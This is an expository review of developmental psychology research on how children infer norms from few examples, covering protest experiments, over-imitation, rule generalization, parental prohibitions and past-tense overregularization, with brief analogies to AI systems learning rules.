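On average, children protested in 2.47 of the four tasks when the adult seemed to recognize the action and in 1.13 when the adult seemed to invent it. These averages include both normative and imperative protest. Whether the adult had addressed the child made no significant difference (p = 0.93).

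Children also copied the adult more faithfully in the recognizing conditions, in 2.56 tasks on average compared with 1.75, so they might have been objecting only because Max did something different from what they had just done. Schmidt and colleagues checked this by looking only at tasks where the child had copied the action in full. Children protested in 70% of these when the adult had seemed to recognize the action and in 42% when the adult had seemed to invent it. Children who had not copied at all almost never protested, so copying mattered, but it did not account for the whole difference.

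One demonstration was therefore enough for most of these children to object to an alternative at least once. They also protested in more than a quarter of the tasks when the adult was plainly improvising, even though they then had little reason to infer a norm. They may have been watching for mistakes because Max had already made some in the warm-up. Schmidt and colleagues also suggest that young children may be "promiscuous normativists", who assume by default that what adults do follows a norm.

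In Bayesian terms, that default would be a high prior probability that a norm exists, and the adult's apparent familiarity would be evidence that raises that probability further. A high prior lets a learner infer norms quickly, but it also leads the learner to infer some that don't exist. An assistant that treated every office habit as a rule would likewise need only one example of each, but it would mistake some ordinary habits for rules.

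### Whether children need teaching signals

The psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely had proposed a different explanation of how children learn so much from one demonstration. A child who sees a single action cannot tell whether it is a general way of doing things or something that this person happened to do today. On their theory of natural pedagogy, people solve this problem by signaling when they are teaching. The theory holds that eye contact or hearing their own name makes children ready to treat what follows as general knowledge, and that this readiness is specific to humans. If adults tend to give these signals when they have something worth passing on, children can generalize from one example without working out which of the many things adults do are worth learning.

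The theory predicts that children will imitate and protest more after the adult has addressed them, but Schmidt and colleagues found neither increase. Fourteen of the 16 children who watched a stranger confidently use the objects at another table protested at least once. Addressing the child also did not increase protest when the adult seemed to be improvising, even though protest in that condition was low enough to rise considerably.

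A defender of natural pedagogy could say that the stranger was teaching in a sense, by sitting near a child with toy-like objects and showing an attitude toward them. Schmidt and colleagues anticipate this reply and point out that the stranger gave none of the signals usually named in the theory, such as eye contact. If any display of attitude counts as teaching, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the theory.

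The experiment is good evidence that three-year-olds can infer a norm without being addressed. It is weaker evidence that teaching signals never help, because a small benefit could go unnoticed with only 16 children in each group. Such signals might also matter more at younger ages, or when the adult's manner gives no clue whether the action is established.

### Repetitions, younger children and other societies

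Brandl and colleagues list eleven studies from 2008 to 2013 that used the protest method to study games, pretend play, property and harm. In all of them, children protested more at violations than at matched acts that broke no norm, but Rakoczy or Tomasello took part in most of the studies. The miniature daxing game had no control condition, so it replicates only half of the original finding.

Later work by Schmidt and others extended the method to children of 18 months. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes (2023) describes toddlers who watched an adult put an object somewhere. When a puppet moved it differently, they intervened, some by putting the object where the adult had. Putting an object back is more ambiguous than saying "it doesn't go like this", so the age at which children can be said to start inferring norms depends a good deal on what counts as evidence.

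Nearly all participants in the early studies came from Europe or North America. Kanngiesser, Schäfer and colleagues (2022), in *Children across societies enforce conventional norms but in culturally variable ways*, tested 376 children aged five to eight in eight societies, three urban (Leipzig, Pune and La Plata) and five rural (in Namibia, Kenya, Bolivia and Argentina). Half of the children learned from a video to sort blocks by color, and half to sort them by shape. One child then watched another play. In some pairs, the two children had learned different rules without knowing it. Observers in these pairs intervened about 3.5 times as often as observers in pairs that had learned the same rule.

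Observers intervened more in the conflict condition in every society, though the evidence was least clear in Leipzig. The Haiǁom children of Namibia intervened the most and the Leipzig children the least. The researchers had instead expected more enforcement in large urban societies and possibly none among the Haiǁom, former hunter-gatherers who tolerate children's disobedience. All the children played with matching partners first and conflicting ones second, so they may have grown more comfortable intervening during the session, but this seems unlikely to explain so large a difference between the conditions.

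When objecting, children in the five rural communities clearly preferred imperatives such as "don't do it" to statements of the rule, while children in the three cities used both about equally. A researcher who accepted only normative language as evidence would therefore have underestimated enforcement in the rural communities, and in much the same way would have underestimated it among the two-year-olds in the daxing game.

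These children were older than the ones in the German studies, and they had heard "this is how you play this game" in the video. Kanngiesser and colleagues therefore show that enforcement is widespread, but it is still unknown whether children everywhere would infer a norm from a single silent demonstration.

### A specialized norm psychology or general learning

In 2006 the philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich proposed that people inherit psychological mechanisms specialized for norms. One part detects signs that a norm exists and works out its content. Another stores the rule and motivates the person to follow it and to punish those who don't. The rules themselves come from the surrounding culture. Supporters can point out that every known society has norms, that children enforce them from an early age, and that people readily follow them without any obvious reward. Similarly,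 *Differences in the Social Motivations and Emotions of Humans* (2023) describes a motivation to enforce group norms that appears at around age three and has no counterpart in other apes.

Heyes argues that none of this shows that people evolved a mechanism specifically for norms. Reading is important in many societies, and nobody thinks people evolved a mechanism for it. Every society might have norms because all societies face similar problems of cooperation and use the same general abilities to solve them. Early enforcement would suggest innateness only if children had not yet had the chance to learn it, and adults constantly reveal their attitudes through remarks and emotional reactions.

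Heyes also cites evidence that people confuse what is common with what is required. In one study, children aged four to thirteen heard that members of a group usually listened to a certain kind of music. The children disapproved of a member who listened to something else, and gave reasons such as "that's not allowed". A mechanism dedicated to norms ought to be better at ignoring habits, though it might have evolved to treat a habit as a norm when in doubt.

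Heyes argues that a young child objects to the puppet because the unexpected action is unpleasant in itself, and because the child anticipates missing the approval that usually follows when things go the adult's way, rather than because the child is applying a rule. The child has learned that saying "No!" and "must" gets other people to change what they are doing. Children learn to think about rules as such later, through conversation. Heyes calls this ability a cognitive gadget, a specialized way of thinking that people inherit culturally.

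The existing experiments give some reason to doubt this account. Schmidt and colleagues showed children the same action, equally recently, whether the adult seemed to recognize it or invent it, so familiarity alone cannot explain why protest more than doubled when the adult seemed to recognize it. Heyes could answer that children have more often earned approval by copying adults who act without hesitation. That may be true, but nobody had measured what these children had earned approval for, so Heyes proposes experiments that would manipulate what children earn approval for.

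| Change to the experiment | If general learning explains protest | If a specialized mechanism explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Make the puppet's action as familiar as the adult's | Protest declines | Little effect |
| First reward children for doing the opposite of an adult | Children object when the puppet copies the adult | Little effect |
| Reward children for copying careless models or outsiders | They readily learn to copy them | They learn this with difficulty or not at all |

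The reward experiment in the second row might not distinguish between the two accounts. A child who has just earned several rewards for doing the opposite could reasonably infer that this is the rule of the game, and would then object for the same reason as before. Varying how familiar the actions are looks like a better test. Researchers could let children see one action many times from adults who are obviously fiddling about, and another action once from an adult who seems to know what it is for. Children should object to the second action if protest is a reaction to the unfamiliar, and to the first if they are inferring a norm.

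Even a clear result would leave open a third possibility, that children represent rules from early on but infer them with general abilities. Nichols holds roughly this position, and Heyes cites Nichols's work on Bayesian rule learning with approval. Heyes doubts that children really understand a norm after one demonstration, since they have no evidence that anyone else acts that way or approves of it. But children would not need much more evidence if they had already learned that adults who handle odd objects confidently are usually following some convention.

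Showing where such an ability comes from is harder still. *Neural computations in children's third-party interventions* (2021) reports that parents' sensitivity to injustice predicted their preschoolers' early brain responses to norm violations, which predicted whether the child intervened. This is consistent with children learning at home, but parents also pass on their genes. The cross-cultural results do not settle the question either, because five-year-olds everywhere have spent years among people who enforce norms.

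The dispute matters for AI systems because they have no inherited norm psychology. If Heyes is right, a system could still learn norms without one, since norm learning would depend mostly on general learning and extensive exposure to other people's talk about rules. Language models have had that exposure through their training text, but without taking part in the interactions through which children learn.

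### From demonstrations to corrections

Most of these experiments show children an acceptable action and test whether they infer that an alternative is wrong. A correction instead marks one act as wrong and may leave the right one unstated. The children who objected to Max's alternative inferred from the demonstration that other acts were forbidden, much as the adults in *Unspoken Rules* did from a permission. We therefore can't conclude from the children's speed how much they would have inferred from a reprimand.

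The experiments also do not show how learning builds up with evidence. Schmidt and colleagues gave one demonstration per task, so they did not measure how much a second or third would have added.

The sorting game does include some real corrections, from one child to another. Only 20 of the 188 players switched to the observer's rule. Those who switched had faced an average of 22.3 interventions, compared with 8.8 for those who didn't, and each additional intervention was associated with a 15% higher likelihood of switching. This doesn't look much like learning from a few corrections, but the players had good reason to keep their own rule. They had learned it from an adult on video, and the child correcting them seemed to have it wrong.

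In a more direct test, an adult would reprimand a child once or twice for tipping the board, without giving a reason or showing another way to play. The experimenters could then see whether the child objects when Max tips the same board, and whether the child also objects when he tips a different one.

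## Experiments on how far children extend a rule

Children who object when Max tips the board evidently think the rule applies to him, but the daxing experiments did not test who else they thought it applied to. In the experiment about the imaginary island of Glerks and Hibbles, learners saw the four rule-breakers and then judged who else was breaking the rule. This experiment is also closer than the daxing games to learning from a few corrections.

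### Adults on the island

Partington and colleagues first ran the experiment online with 480 adults. The four rule-breakers always came from one group, which made up 20%, 50%, 80% or all of the island's hundred or so inhabitants. Participants judged three other ribbon-wearers: one from the same group, one from outside it, and a purple, spiky visitor called a Zorg. They stated the rule in their own words, then repeated the task with hats instead of ribbons.

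The table shows how widely the children applied the rule. It leaves out the 12% of trials in which their answers fitted none of the three patterns.

| Sampled group's share of the island | Rule applies only to that group | Also to one of the two outsiders | To everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 54% | 22% | 24% |
| 50% | 45% | 18% | 37% |
| 80% | 43% | 13% | 44% |
| 100% | 19% | 10% | 71% |

The smaller the sampled group, the more often adults confined the rule to it, as the size principle predicts. The largest change came when the island had no second group. As the sampled group grew from 20% to 80% of the island, the share of adults who confined the rule to it fell by only 11 percentage points, although the share who applied the rule to everyone nearly doubled. The rules that adults stated themselves showed a similar trend, with 30% covering everyone when the sampled group was 20% of the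 island, 50% when it was 80%, and 78% when it was the whole island.

### Younger children apply the rule to everyone

The researchers then ran the 20% and 80% versions over video calls with 120 children, 30 at each age from five to eight.

| Age | Sampled group's share of the island | Rule applies only to that group | Also to one of the two outsiders | To everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–6 | 20% | 4 of 47 trials (9%) | 14 (30%) | 29 (62%) |
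| 5–6 | 80% | 7 of 45 trials (16%) | 12 (27%) | 26 (58%) |
| 7–8 | 20% | 17 of 51 trials (33%) | 22 (43%) | 12 (24%) |
| 7–8 | 80% | 8 of 45 trials (18%) | 12 (27%) | 25 (56%) |

The seven- and eight-year-olds responded to group size much as adults did. The five- and six-year-olds applied the rule to everyone in about 60% of trials, whichever group the examples came from. If the real rule covered only the Glerks, most of the younger children would have overgeneralized it after four clear examples.

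The younger children may still have noticed the statistics. Partington and colleagues report that when these children could put the rule into words, their wording did vary with group size. Among children of all ages, 45% of stated rules covered only the sampled group when that group was small, compared with 31% when it was large. The researchers also cite evidence that three- and four-year-olds can reason about samples in other settings. If someone keeps picking blue flowers out of a box that holds mostly red circles, children of that age conclude that the person likes blue flowers. Young children may be able to reason this way but expect rules, unlike likes and dislikes, to be general.

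The age difference is somewhat uncertain. The researchers dropped 22% of the children's trials because the child had not applied the rule even to another member of the sampled group. They also split the children into two age bands to examine an interaction that was borderline when they analyzed age in years (p = 0.046 for the visitor and 0.075 for the other group). A larger study might find a more gradual change with age.

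### Wider rules than the model predicts

Partington and colleagues compared these answers with those of a Bayesian model that initially gives the narrow and wide rules equal probability. The table shows how often the participants and the model applied the rule to a ribbon-wearer from outside the sampled group.

| Sampled group's share of the island | Unbiased model | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
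| 20% | under 1% | 28% | 52% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% | not tested |
| 80% | 29% | 48% | 55% |
| 100% | 50% | 70% | not tested |

Adults and children both inferred wider rules than the model did. In the 20% condition, the figure for wide rules was 66% among five- and six-year-olds and 38% among older children, who did not differ significantly from adults. The researchers inferred from the gap between people and the model that people have an inclusive prior. This prior may be an overhypothesis that norms usually apply broadly. Alternatively, people may give extra weight to a wide rule once they see that it fits the evidence.

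A prior alone does not fit the adult figures very well. Suppose the share of adults who gave the wide answer equals a typical adult's probability that the rule was wide. To reach 28% after four Glerks, that adult must have started with odds of about 240 to 1 for the wide rule. The same calculation gives about 10 to 1 for the 50% condition and a little over 2 to 1 for the other two. But the researchers assigned people to conditions at random, so the starting odds should have been about the same in every condition.

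The figures make more sense if adults treated the four examples as roughly one piece of evidence, which puts the starting odds between 1.2 and 2.3 to 1 in every condition. People might reasonably do this if they suspected that the video's maker had singled out one group on purpose, like the warden who patrols only the Glerks' end of the island. This is only a guess, because nobody varied the number of examples. If it is right, repeated corrections of the same kind add less evidence than the formula implies.

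Some of the wide answers were probably careless. In the 20% condition, adults failed to apply the rule to another member of the sampled group about 10% of the time. If they were guessing on those trials, a similar rate of guessing in the other direction would account for about ten of the 28 percentage points. Adults are therefore probably less biased toward wide rules than the comparison with the model suggests.

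### Treating a group's habits as obligations

Many psychologists think that children start learning norms by seeing people as members of groups. On this view, children infer that members of a group ought to do what the group usually does, and assume that this obligation applies only to members.

The best evidence comes from studies in which nobody mentions a rule. Steven Roberts, Susan Gelman and Arnold Ho told participants what two groups, Hibbles and Glerks, typically did, such as which berries they ate or which toys they played with, and then showed them a Hibble who behaved like a Glerk. According to the University of Michigan's *Kids think stereotypes reflect how world should be*, children aged 4 to 13 thought it was bad for individuals not to behave like the rest of their group. The groups were imaginary and the habits harmless, so the children had no practical reason to disapprove.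 In *Should Individuals Think Like Their Group?*, Roberts, Ho and Gelman (2021) extended the finding to beliefs. Their 303 participants, who included children and adults, tended to disapprove of people whose beliefs differed from their group's.

In BOLD's *Children are little conformists by nature*, one of the researchers behind these studies recalls that he was untangling the hair of his sister's Barbie as a child when his best friend ran over yelling, "You play with dolls!" The friend took it for granted that boys did not do that.

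This account also explains how children can learn norms from very little evidence. A child who heard a single remark such as "Hibbles eat red berries" would learn both what the norm is and whom it covers, without anyone listing the exceptions. The psychologists Lisa Chalik and Marjorie Rhodes argue that children expect every norm to cover only certain people. Supporters of the account also argue that natural selection would have favored learners who quickly picked up local norms, because norms help the members of a group to coordinate. Children also favor their own group even when an experimenter has just assigned them to it at random.

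The island experiment counts against part of this account. The same proportion of each group wore ribbons, so a bias toward group habits cannot explain why adults and older children changed their answers when the sampled group was smaller. Most of the younger children also applied the rule to a visiting Zorg, which they would not have done if they assumed that every rule applies only to members of the group.

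Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2021) argue in *Is children's norm learning rational?* that earlier studies used the wrong standard for bias. Earlier researchers had asked whether children gave the narrow answer more often than chance. But if all the evidence concerns one group, it supports the narrow rule better, so an unbiased learner would favor that rule too. When Partington and colleagues reanalyzed results from 1,369 children aged 4 to 13, the children's answers looked reasonable given the evidence they had.

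This reply is effective against the claim that children draw boundaries around groups, but much less so against the claim that they turn habits into obligations. The size principle helps a learner choose between broader and narrower rules, but it gives no reason to think that eating red berries was a rule in the first place. On the island, an experimenter had announced that there was a rule. There was also no difference in habits on the island for children to turn into an obligation. Partington and colleagues accept that their results do not rule out group biases in everyday life, where people belong to the groups in question and mostly see what their own group does.

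The tendency to turn habits into obligations may not be specific to groups. In five studies with 629 children and adults, Tworek and Cimpian linked it to how people explain regularities. Someone who thinks people give roses on Valentine's Day because roses are beautiful can easily conclude that giving roses is good, but someone who attributes the custom to historical accident has less reason to.

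Treating a habit as an obligation is a different mistake from applying a real rule too broadly, so evidence about one is only weak evidence about the other.

### Copying steps that do nothing

Over-imitation looks like a third kind of overreach. In the experiment that started this research, Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed three- and four-year-olds and young chimpanzees how to get a treat out of a puzzle box, including some actions that did nothing. When the box was opaque, both species tended to copy all the actions, which made sense because they couldn't see how the box worked. When it was transparent, the chimpanzees dropped the useless actions but the children kept copying them.

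Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues reviewed 54 studies in *‘Over-imitation’* (2019) and note that the term can mislead, because the children copy exactly what they saw. The copying is excessive only if the goal is to get the treat.

Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, argued that children copy pointless steps because they misunderstand how the object works. On their account, a child who watches an adult do something to an object on purpose automatically assumes that the action helps make it work, which is normally a good way to learn about unfamiliar devices. The researchers first trained children aged three to five to identify pointless steps, such as stroking a plastic jar with a feather before taking a toy out of it. The children still copied pointless steps on new objects, even under time pressure and after the adult had told them to do only what was necessary.

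One of their experiments is hard to explain without causal reasoning. An adult performed the useless actions on a second container, connected by a bridge to the one holding the reward. For other children, the researchers removed the connection, so nothing done to the second container could affect the reward. Each child then took a turn alone, having been told to avoid "silly and extra" actions. The children copied the useless actions when the containers were connected, but when the containers were separate, copying fell to the level of children who had seen no such demonstration. If children copied only to please the adult or follow a rule, the connection should not have mattered.

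The rival explanation is that children think the useless action is part of how the task is supposed to be done. Kenward, Karlsson and Persson tested this in 2011 by asking three- and five-year-olds, before their turn, what they were going to do and why. Most planned to do both the necessary and the unnecessary action. They could explain what the necessary one was for, but often said they didn't know why they would do the other. So they did not seem to have a false belief about how the box worked, unless it was one they couldn't put into words. In later studies by Kenward and by Keupp and others, children protested when a puppet skipped the useless step, and some called this wrong. Simply wanting to be like the adult would not give them a reason to correct a puppet.

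Children also copy useless steps when there is no effect they could mistakenly credit to those steps. Hoehl and colleagues describe experiments in which the adult performed the useless actions after the goal had been reached, or with no goal at all, and children still copied them at high rates. In another experiment, with children aged five to eight and very simple, familiar objects, those who had copied a useless action were more likely to call it "silly" afterwards. In a 2011 experiment, children racing an orangutan puppet kept losing because they stuck to the inefficient method, which they may have considered the fair way to play.

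Keupp and colleagues describe two inferences a child might make after watching an adult do a useless action A, then a useful action B, which produces an effect E. The child might decide that the activity is about getting E, so any effective method will do. Or the child might decide that the activity is doing A and then B to get E, so leaving out A is a mistake even if E still happens. The demonstration is the same in both cases, so the child has to rely on other cues.

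Language is one such cue. *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences* cites studies in which children copied a way of making a necklace more faithfully when the adult described it as a convention than as a means to an end. Hoehl and colleagues report that children also copy more faithfully when several people do the action in the same way, and when the objects end up exactly as they started. Both cues make the action look more like a ritual than a technique.

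By 2019 most researchers had stopped looking for a single cause. Hoehl and colleagues conclude that causal reasoning and social motives both contribute, and that the balance depends on the task and how much pressure the child feels. They note that children did copy actions on unconnected objects in studies where the experimenter stayed in the room. Schleihauf (2020) presents the older causal and social explanations alongside newer ones in which children's strategies depend on their current goal or earlier experience. A mixed account is more plausible than a purely causal or purely social one, but it is harder to test because almost any rate of copying fits some mixture of motives.

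Experiments may also exaggerate how often children over-imitate. The objects are toys, mistakes have no consequences, and the child may think the adult is checking whether they paid attention. A child who copies everything could then be correctly inferring what the adult expects. However, Whiten and colleagues found in 2016 that both children and adults copied a stranger's useless actions on a puzzle box when they did not know they were in an experiment.

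### Which errors shrink with age

Between the ages of 4 and 13, children became less likely to treat a group's habits as obligations, and the University of Michigan reports that adults judged differently. On the island, older children were also less likely to apply a small group's rule to everyone, though adults applied rules more widely than the model did.

Over-imitation, by contrast, increases with age. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) describe the puzzle that infants copy selectively, while older children copy steps that make them less efficient. In a well-known experiment, 14-month-olds saw an adult switch on a lamp with her head. They tended not to copy this if her hands had been occupied, which explained why she had used her head. Failure to understand the object should become rarer with age, so it is probably not the only reason children over-imitate.

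Speidel (2021) raises the possibility that some of the increase in copying with age comes from better memory, with no change in what children think the steps are for. Useless steps make a sequence longer and harder to remember, and older children can remember more. Younger children who leave out a step may have forgotten it rather than judged it useless.

### What makes children hold back

Children's copying is far from automatic. The table lists results from Hoehl and colleagues' review in which something about the situation reduced it.

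| What changed | What children did |
|---|---|
| The adult seemed to perform the useless action by accident | They did not copy it |
| An adult demonstrated only the necessary action first | They used no useless actions, and few of them adopted any after a later demonstration that included some |
| The child explored the box alone before any demonstration | They were less likely to copy useless actions |
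| Two adults used different methods, and only the efficient one stayed in the room | They left out the useless actions |
| The experimenter said that the session was over | Most became efficient in one study, but children kept copying in another |

What children learn first seems to matter a good deal, and may shape how they interpret everything that follows. Unlike a child who starts with the full sequence, a child who already knows that one action is enough has evidence that the others are unnecessary and has learned that the activity is about getting the reward.

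Children also hold back when copying would harm someone else. In a 2016 experiment by Keupp and others, children copied the useless action less often when it made the experimenter lose a valuable item, whether the adult had presented the task as a convention or as a way of getting something done. The loss also changed how they responded to a puppet that performed or skipped the action. They had apparently weighed the rule about the task against a more important one about not harming people, which is good evidence that they were not copying blindly.

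The loss of a reward may be less effective at stopping children from following a rule. Zhao (2023) gave children tasks that involved stacking materials and collecting marshmallows. When the adult had made building a tower the explicit goal, children copied the actions needed to build it, even though this meant giving up a good deal of the reward. When stacking was only a convention to follow before collecting marshmallows, they copied the stacking but found their own, better way to collect the marshmallows. Children seem willing to give up rewards for what they take to be the point of an activity, and to improvise on the rest.

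It is less clear how long over-imitation lasts, and most of the evidence comes from a narrow range of societies. In *Irrelevant-action imitation is short-term and contextual*, Kline, Gervais and colleagues (2020) studied two populations that earlier research had neglected and concluded that the copying was temporary and depended on the setting.

The closest thing to a correction in this research is a 2014 experiment by Hoehl and others with five-year-olds. One adult showed the child a method full of useless actions, and a second adult then showed the efficient one. The children took their turns alone and could get the reward however they liked. If the second adult spoke to the child and made eye contact, the children switched to the efficient method. If the second adult was a stranger who ignored them, those who had learned the useless actions from a friendly adult kept doing them. Earlier,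 Lyons and colleagues had found that telling children to do only what was necessary often made no difference. The two experiments used different objects and procedures, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a general instruction does less to stop children copying useless actions than showing them which steps to leave out.

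## Recordings of everyday talk: how children are corrected and recover from errors

In the experiments with Max and the island, researchers decided how much evidence each child received. At home, that amount depends mostly on parents. So the claim that children learn norms from very little evidence rests partly on how often parents correct them and what parents say when they do.

Writers who make that claim often cite Cole Wright and Bartsch (2008), *Portraits of Early Moral Sensibility in Two Children's Everyday Conversations*. The study searched transcripts of family talk for words such as "good", "wrong" and "mean", and found 1,333 moral conversations involving two children aged two and a half to five. Partington and colleagues relied on it to argue that moral instruction is rare and mostly consists of bare prohibitions. Kleiman-Weiner (2017) cites it for the narrower point that children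 rarely hear anyone state abstract moral principles.

A search for words like "good" and "mean" would miss most bare prohibitions, such as "Don't!", so it cannot show how many the children heard. The conversations it did find contained more than prohibitions. The children tended to take an active part, and talked mainly to give or ask for reasons, to communicate feelings, and to approve or disapprove.

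### How often parents step in

Direct observation gives much better figures for prohibitions. Dahl (2016), in *Mothers’ Insistence when Prohibiting Infants from Harming Others in Everyday Interactions*, followed 26 families in the western United States. Observers filmed each family at home for two and a half hours when the child was 14 months old, and most families again at 19 and 24 months. They logged every situation in which the mother tried to stop the child or criticized what the child had done. Over 72 visits, they recorded 1,861 situations involving harm, safety or inconvenience, an average of 10.3 an hour.

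An older study found broadly similar rates. Hart and Risley, in *The early catastrophe* (2003), report on 42 families whom they observed for an hour a month until the child turned three. Children heard an average of five prohibitions an hour in professional families, seven in working-class families and 11 in families on welfare. Hart and Risley assume that a child is awake for about 100 hours a week, or 5,200 hours a year. On that assumption, the yearly totals are:

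- professional families: 5 × 5,200 = 26,000
- working-class families: 7 × 5,200 = 36,400
- families on welfare: 11 × 5,200 = 57,200
- Dahl's families: 10.3 × 5,200 = 53,560

These totals are probably too high, since they assume that parents interact with a child all day as much as they do during a visit. Dahl scheduled visits to include a meal and an older sibling, both of which give a toddler plenty of chances to get into trouble. But even four hours a day at these rates would add up to between 7,300 (5 × 4 × 365) and about 16,000 (11 × 4 × 365) a year.

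The differences between social classes are less certain than the overall scale. Only six of Hart and Risley's families were on welfare. *Everyday language input and production in 1,001 children from six continents* (Bergelson, 2023) found that socioeconomic status did not explain how much adult talk children heard, but this does not settle whether prohibitions differ by class.

Parents also tell children what to do, which is different from correcting them. Bailey, in *An Observational Study of Mothers' Commands and Their Young Children's Responses*, watched 15 mothers with firstborn children of about 14 months and recorded roughly one command every two minutes. Most commands told the child to do something, so counting every command as a correction would considerably inflate the number of corrections.

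### Many corrections, but few for each convention

Even several thousand prohibitions a year, let alone tens of thousands, are hard to call sparse. But a child has many norms to learn, and most of these prohibitions don't concern any particular one. The next table divides Dahl's situations by type and gives hourly rates based on the 180 hours of visits (72 × 2.5).

| What the mother objected to | Per hour | In a 5,200-hour year | At four hours a day |
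|---|---|---|---|
| Harming others, such as hitting or biting | 0.67 | 3,500 | 970 |
| Danger to the child, such as climbing on furniture | 3.9 | 20,200 | 5,700 |
| Inconvenience, such as spilling food | 5.8 | 30,100 | 8,500 |
| Breaking a social convention | 0.2 | 1,100 | 320 |

Conventions are the closest of these to the arbitrary norms of an office, but they made up only about 2% of the situations, or one every four or five hours. If a household had 50 conventions and enforced them equally, a child would hear 6 to 23 corrections a year for each. So the premise that children learn from few corrections may hold for individual conventions, though it is badly wrong about corrections in general.

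Dahl's visits ended at age two, and mothers may enforce conventions more once children are older. Children can also learn conventions without breaking them. *Learning conventions and conventionality through conversation* describes systematic cues that parents give about how people behave and use words and objects.

The thousands of other corrections could also help by giving the child a better prior for the next rule. A three-year-old who infers a rule from one demonstration is therefore using far more evidence than that demonstration.

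### Insistence and reasons

Dahl mainly studied whether mothers respond differently to different kinds of misbehavior. They did, and the differences could help a child tell which prohibitions matter most.

| | Harm to others | Danger to the child | Inconvenience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child had already completed the act | 33% | 7% | 10% |
| Commands that were direct ("Don't hit") | 90% | 76% | 73% |
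| Mother's actions that used physical force | 18% | 15% | 11% |
| Mother tried to distract the child | 4% | 11% | 11% |
| Mother compromised or gave in | 2.5% | 7% | 10% |
| Child complied at once | 59% | 42% | 46% |

Coders rated the possible injury higher when the child was at risk (2.94 on average) than when the child harmed others (2.05). Dahl suggests that mothers still insist more on not harming others because they consider it important, cannot easily prevent such harm, and cannot count on the act itself to hurt the child who does it. Biting a sibling may not teach a toddler anything without a parent's help, unlike touching a hot heater.

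Most interventions came before the child had finished the act, which makes the correction harder to interpret. If a mother says "no" to a toddler who is reaching for a cup near the edge of a table, the child has to work out whether she objects to reaching, to touching the cup or to what might happen next. If she gives in, it could mean that the rule has an exception or that she is tired of arguing.

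A reason can remove some of this ambiguity. Mothers gave one in 41% of situations, with no significant difference between the three types, but the content of their reasons differed. They mentioned the harm in 63% of situations where they explained an objection to harming others, danger to the child in 44% of explained safety situations, and mess or damage in 25% of explained situations involving inconvenience. This fits earlier work by the psychologist Judith Smetana and others, in which adults also responded differently to harm and to breaches of convention.

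A child who is told "That'll hurt your sister" after hitting her has grounds to apply the correction to biting and kicking too. Other reasons limit how far a correction applies. A mother who says not to get the toys out because the family is about to leave for Grandpa's house makes clear that she is objecting only for today. Dahl's coders put remarks like this under "other reasons", which appeared in 45% of explained situations involving inconvenience. A child who heard only "don't" in such a case could easily mistake a temporary request for a household rule.

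Mothers rarely stated a rule in general terms, as in "We don't run in the stairs". They did so in 11% to 17% of the situations they explained, depending on the type, or roughly 5% of all situations. That is still about one general rule every two hours, so a toddler may hear hundreds or thousands of them in a year.

It is less clear how much reasons help. Fourteen-month-olds understand little of what adults say, and Dahl did not test whether children who heard a reason later applied the rule more accurately. In laboratory studies of mothers keeping toddlers away from a forbidden object, mothers who reasoned more when their children were older toddlers tended to have more socially competent children. Mothers' use of prohibitions showed no such relationship. But socially competent children may also be easier to reason with.

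### How children come to say "goed"

Grammar provides a much more detailed record of children applying a rule too widely and then recovering. Most English verbs form the past tense with "-ed", but about 180 are irregular. Children sometimes extend the regular pattern to these and say "goed" or "comed", an error linguists call overregularization. Marcus (1996), in *Why do children say "breaked"?*, points out that parents almost never make these errors, so children must be doing more than imitating their parents.

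Marcus, Pinker and colleagues (1992), in *Overregularization in language acquisition*, analyzed 11,521 past-tense uses of irregular verbs by 83 children. The median error rate was only 2.5%. Children typically used irregular forms correctly for a long time before making their first error. The errors began around the time they started adding "-ed" reliably to regular verbs. A child who says "went" and later says "goed" has learned a general rule that now competes with the remembered word.

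Marcus, Pinker and colleagues propose that a child stores irregular forms in memory and has a rule that can add "-ed" to any verb. Remembering "went" blocks the rule. If the child fails to retrieve "went" in time, the rule applies and produces "goed". As the memory grows stronger, failures become rarer. The child never has to learn that the rule was wrong, which would explain why recovery does not depend on correction from parents. They also found that children made fewer errors on verbs whose irregular forms their parents used more often, as this account predicts.

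However, a low average can hide long periods of error. In *More overregularizations after all*, Maratsos (2000) reanalyzed recordings of three children. One child, Adam, had an overall error rate of 3.6%, but a rate of 54% on verbs he used fewer than ten times in the recordings. The average mostly reflects common verbs, such as "went", because children say them so often. The recordings also caught only 1% to 2% of what the children said, so an error that appeared once might have been fairly frequent.

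Maslen, Theakston and colleagues (2004), in *A Dense Corpus Study of Past Tense and Plural Overregularization in English*, recorded one boy, Brian, for 330 hours between the ages of two and almost four. For most of that time they captured 8% to 10% of his speech. His overall error rate on irregular verbs was 7.8%, but the rate varied widely and peaked at 43.5% shortly before he turned three.

Brian's mother used the same 52 irregular verbs in the past tense 10,081 times in the recordings. If the recordings caught at most a tenth of what she said, he heard her use them at least 100,000 times. Yet he kept making errors on some verbs after he had heard and produced hundreds of correct examples. He made fewer errors on verbs he heard more often, which fits the blocking account. But Maslen and colleagues argue that the account doesn't explain such long periods of error. They favor accounts in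 which regular and irregular patterns compete and the frequency of each affects the outcome.

Both sides agree that children make fewer errors on irregular forms they hear often. They disagree about why, and about how much exposure should be enough to prevent errors. Either way, children learn the general rule and then take months or years to learn all its exceptions, rather than recovering after a few corrections.

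### Correction without "no"

Parents seldom tell children that their grammar is wrong. When Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon examined recordings of three children in 1970, they found that parents' approval depended mainly on whether what the child said was true. A child could hear "that's right" after a grammatical mistake, or "no" after a well-formed sentence that was false. A learner who treated every "no" as a comment on grammar would often draw the wrong conclusion.

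Parents much more often correct errors indirectly, by rephrasing what the child said. If a child says "He goed home", a parent may reply, "Yes, he went home." Chouinard and Clark (2003), in *Adult reformulations of child errors as negative evidence*, studied these replies in recordings of five children aged two to four, three learning English and two learning French. Adults reformulated sentences with errors more often than they repeated sentences without them, and they reformulated most with younger children. The children sometimes repeated the corrected words in their next turn, or objected when the adult had misunderstood them.

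Chouinard and Clark argue that a reformulation works as a correction because the parent's sentence has the same meaning as the child's but a different form. The child knows what "He goed home" was supposed to mean. If the parent evidently means the same thing but says "went", the difference shows the child where the error is and how to fix it, neither of which a bare "no" would show.

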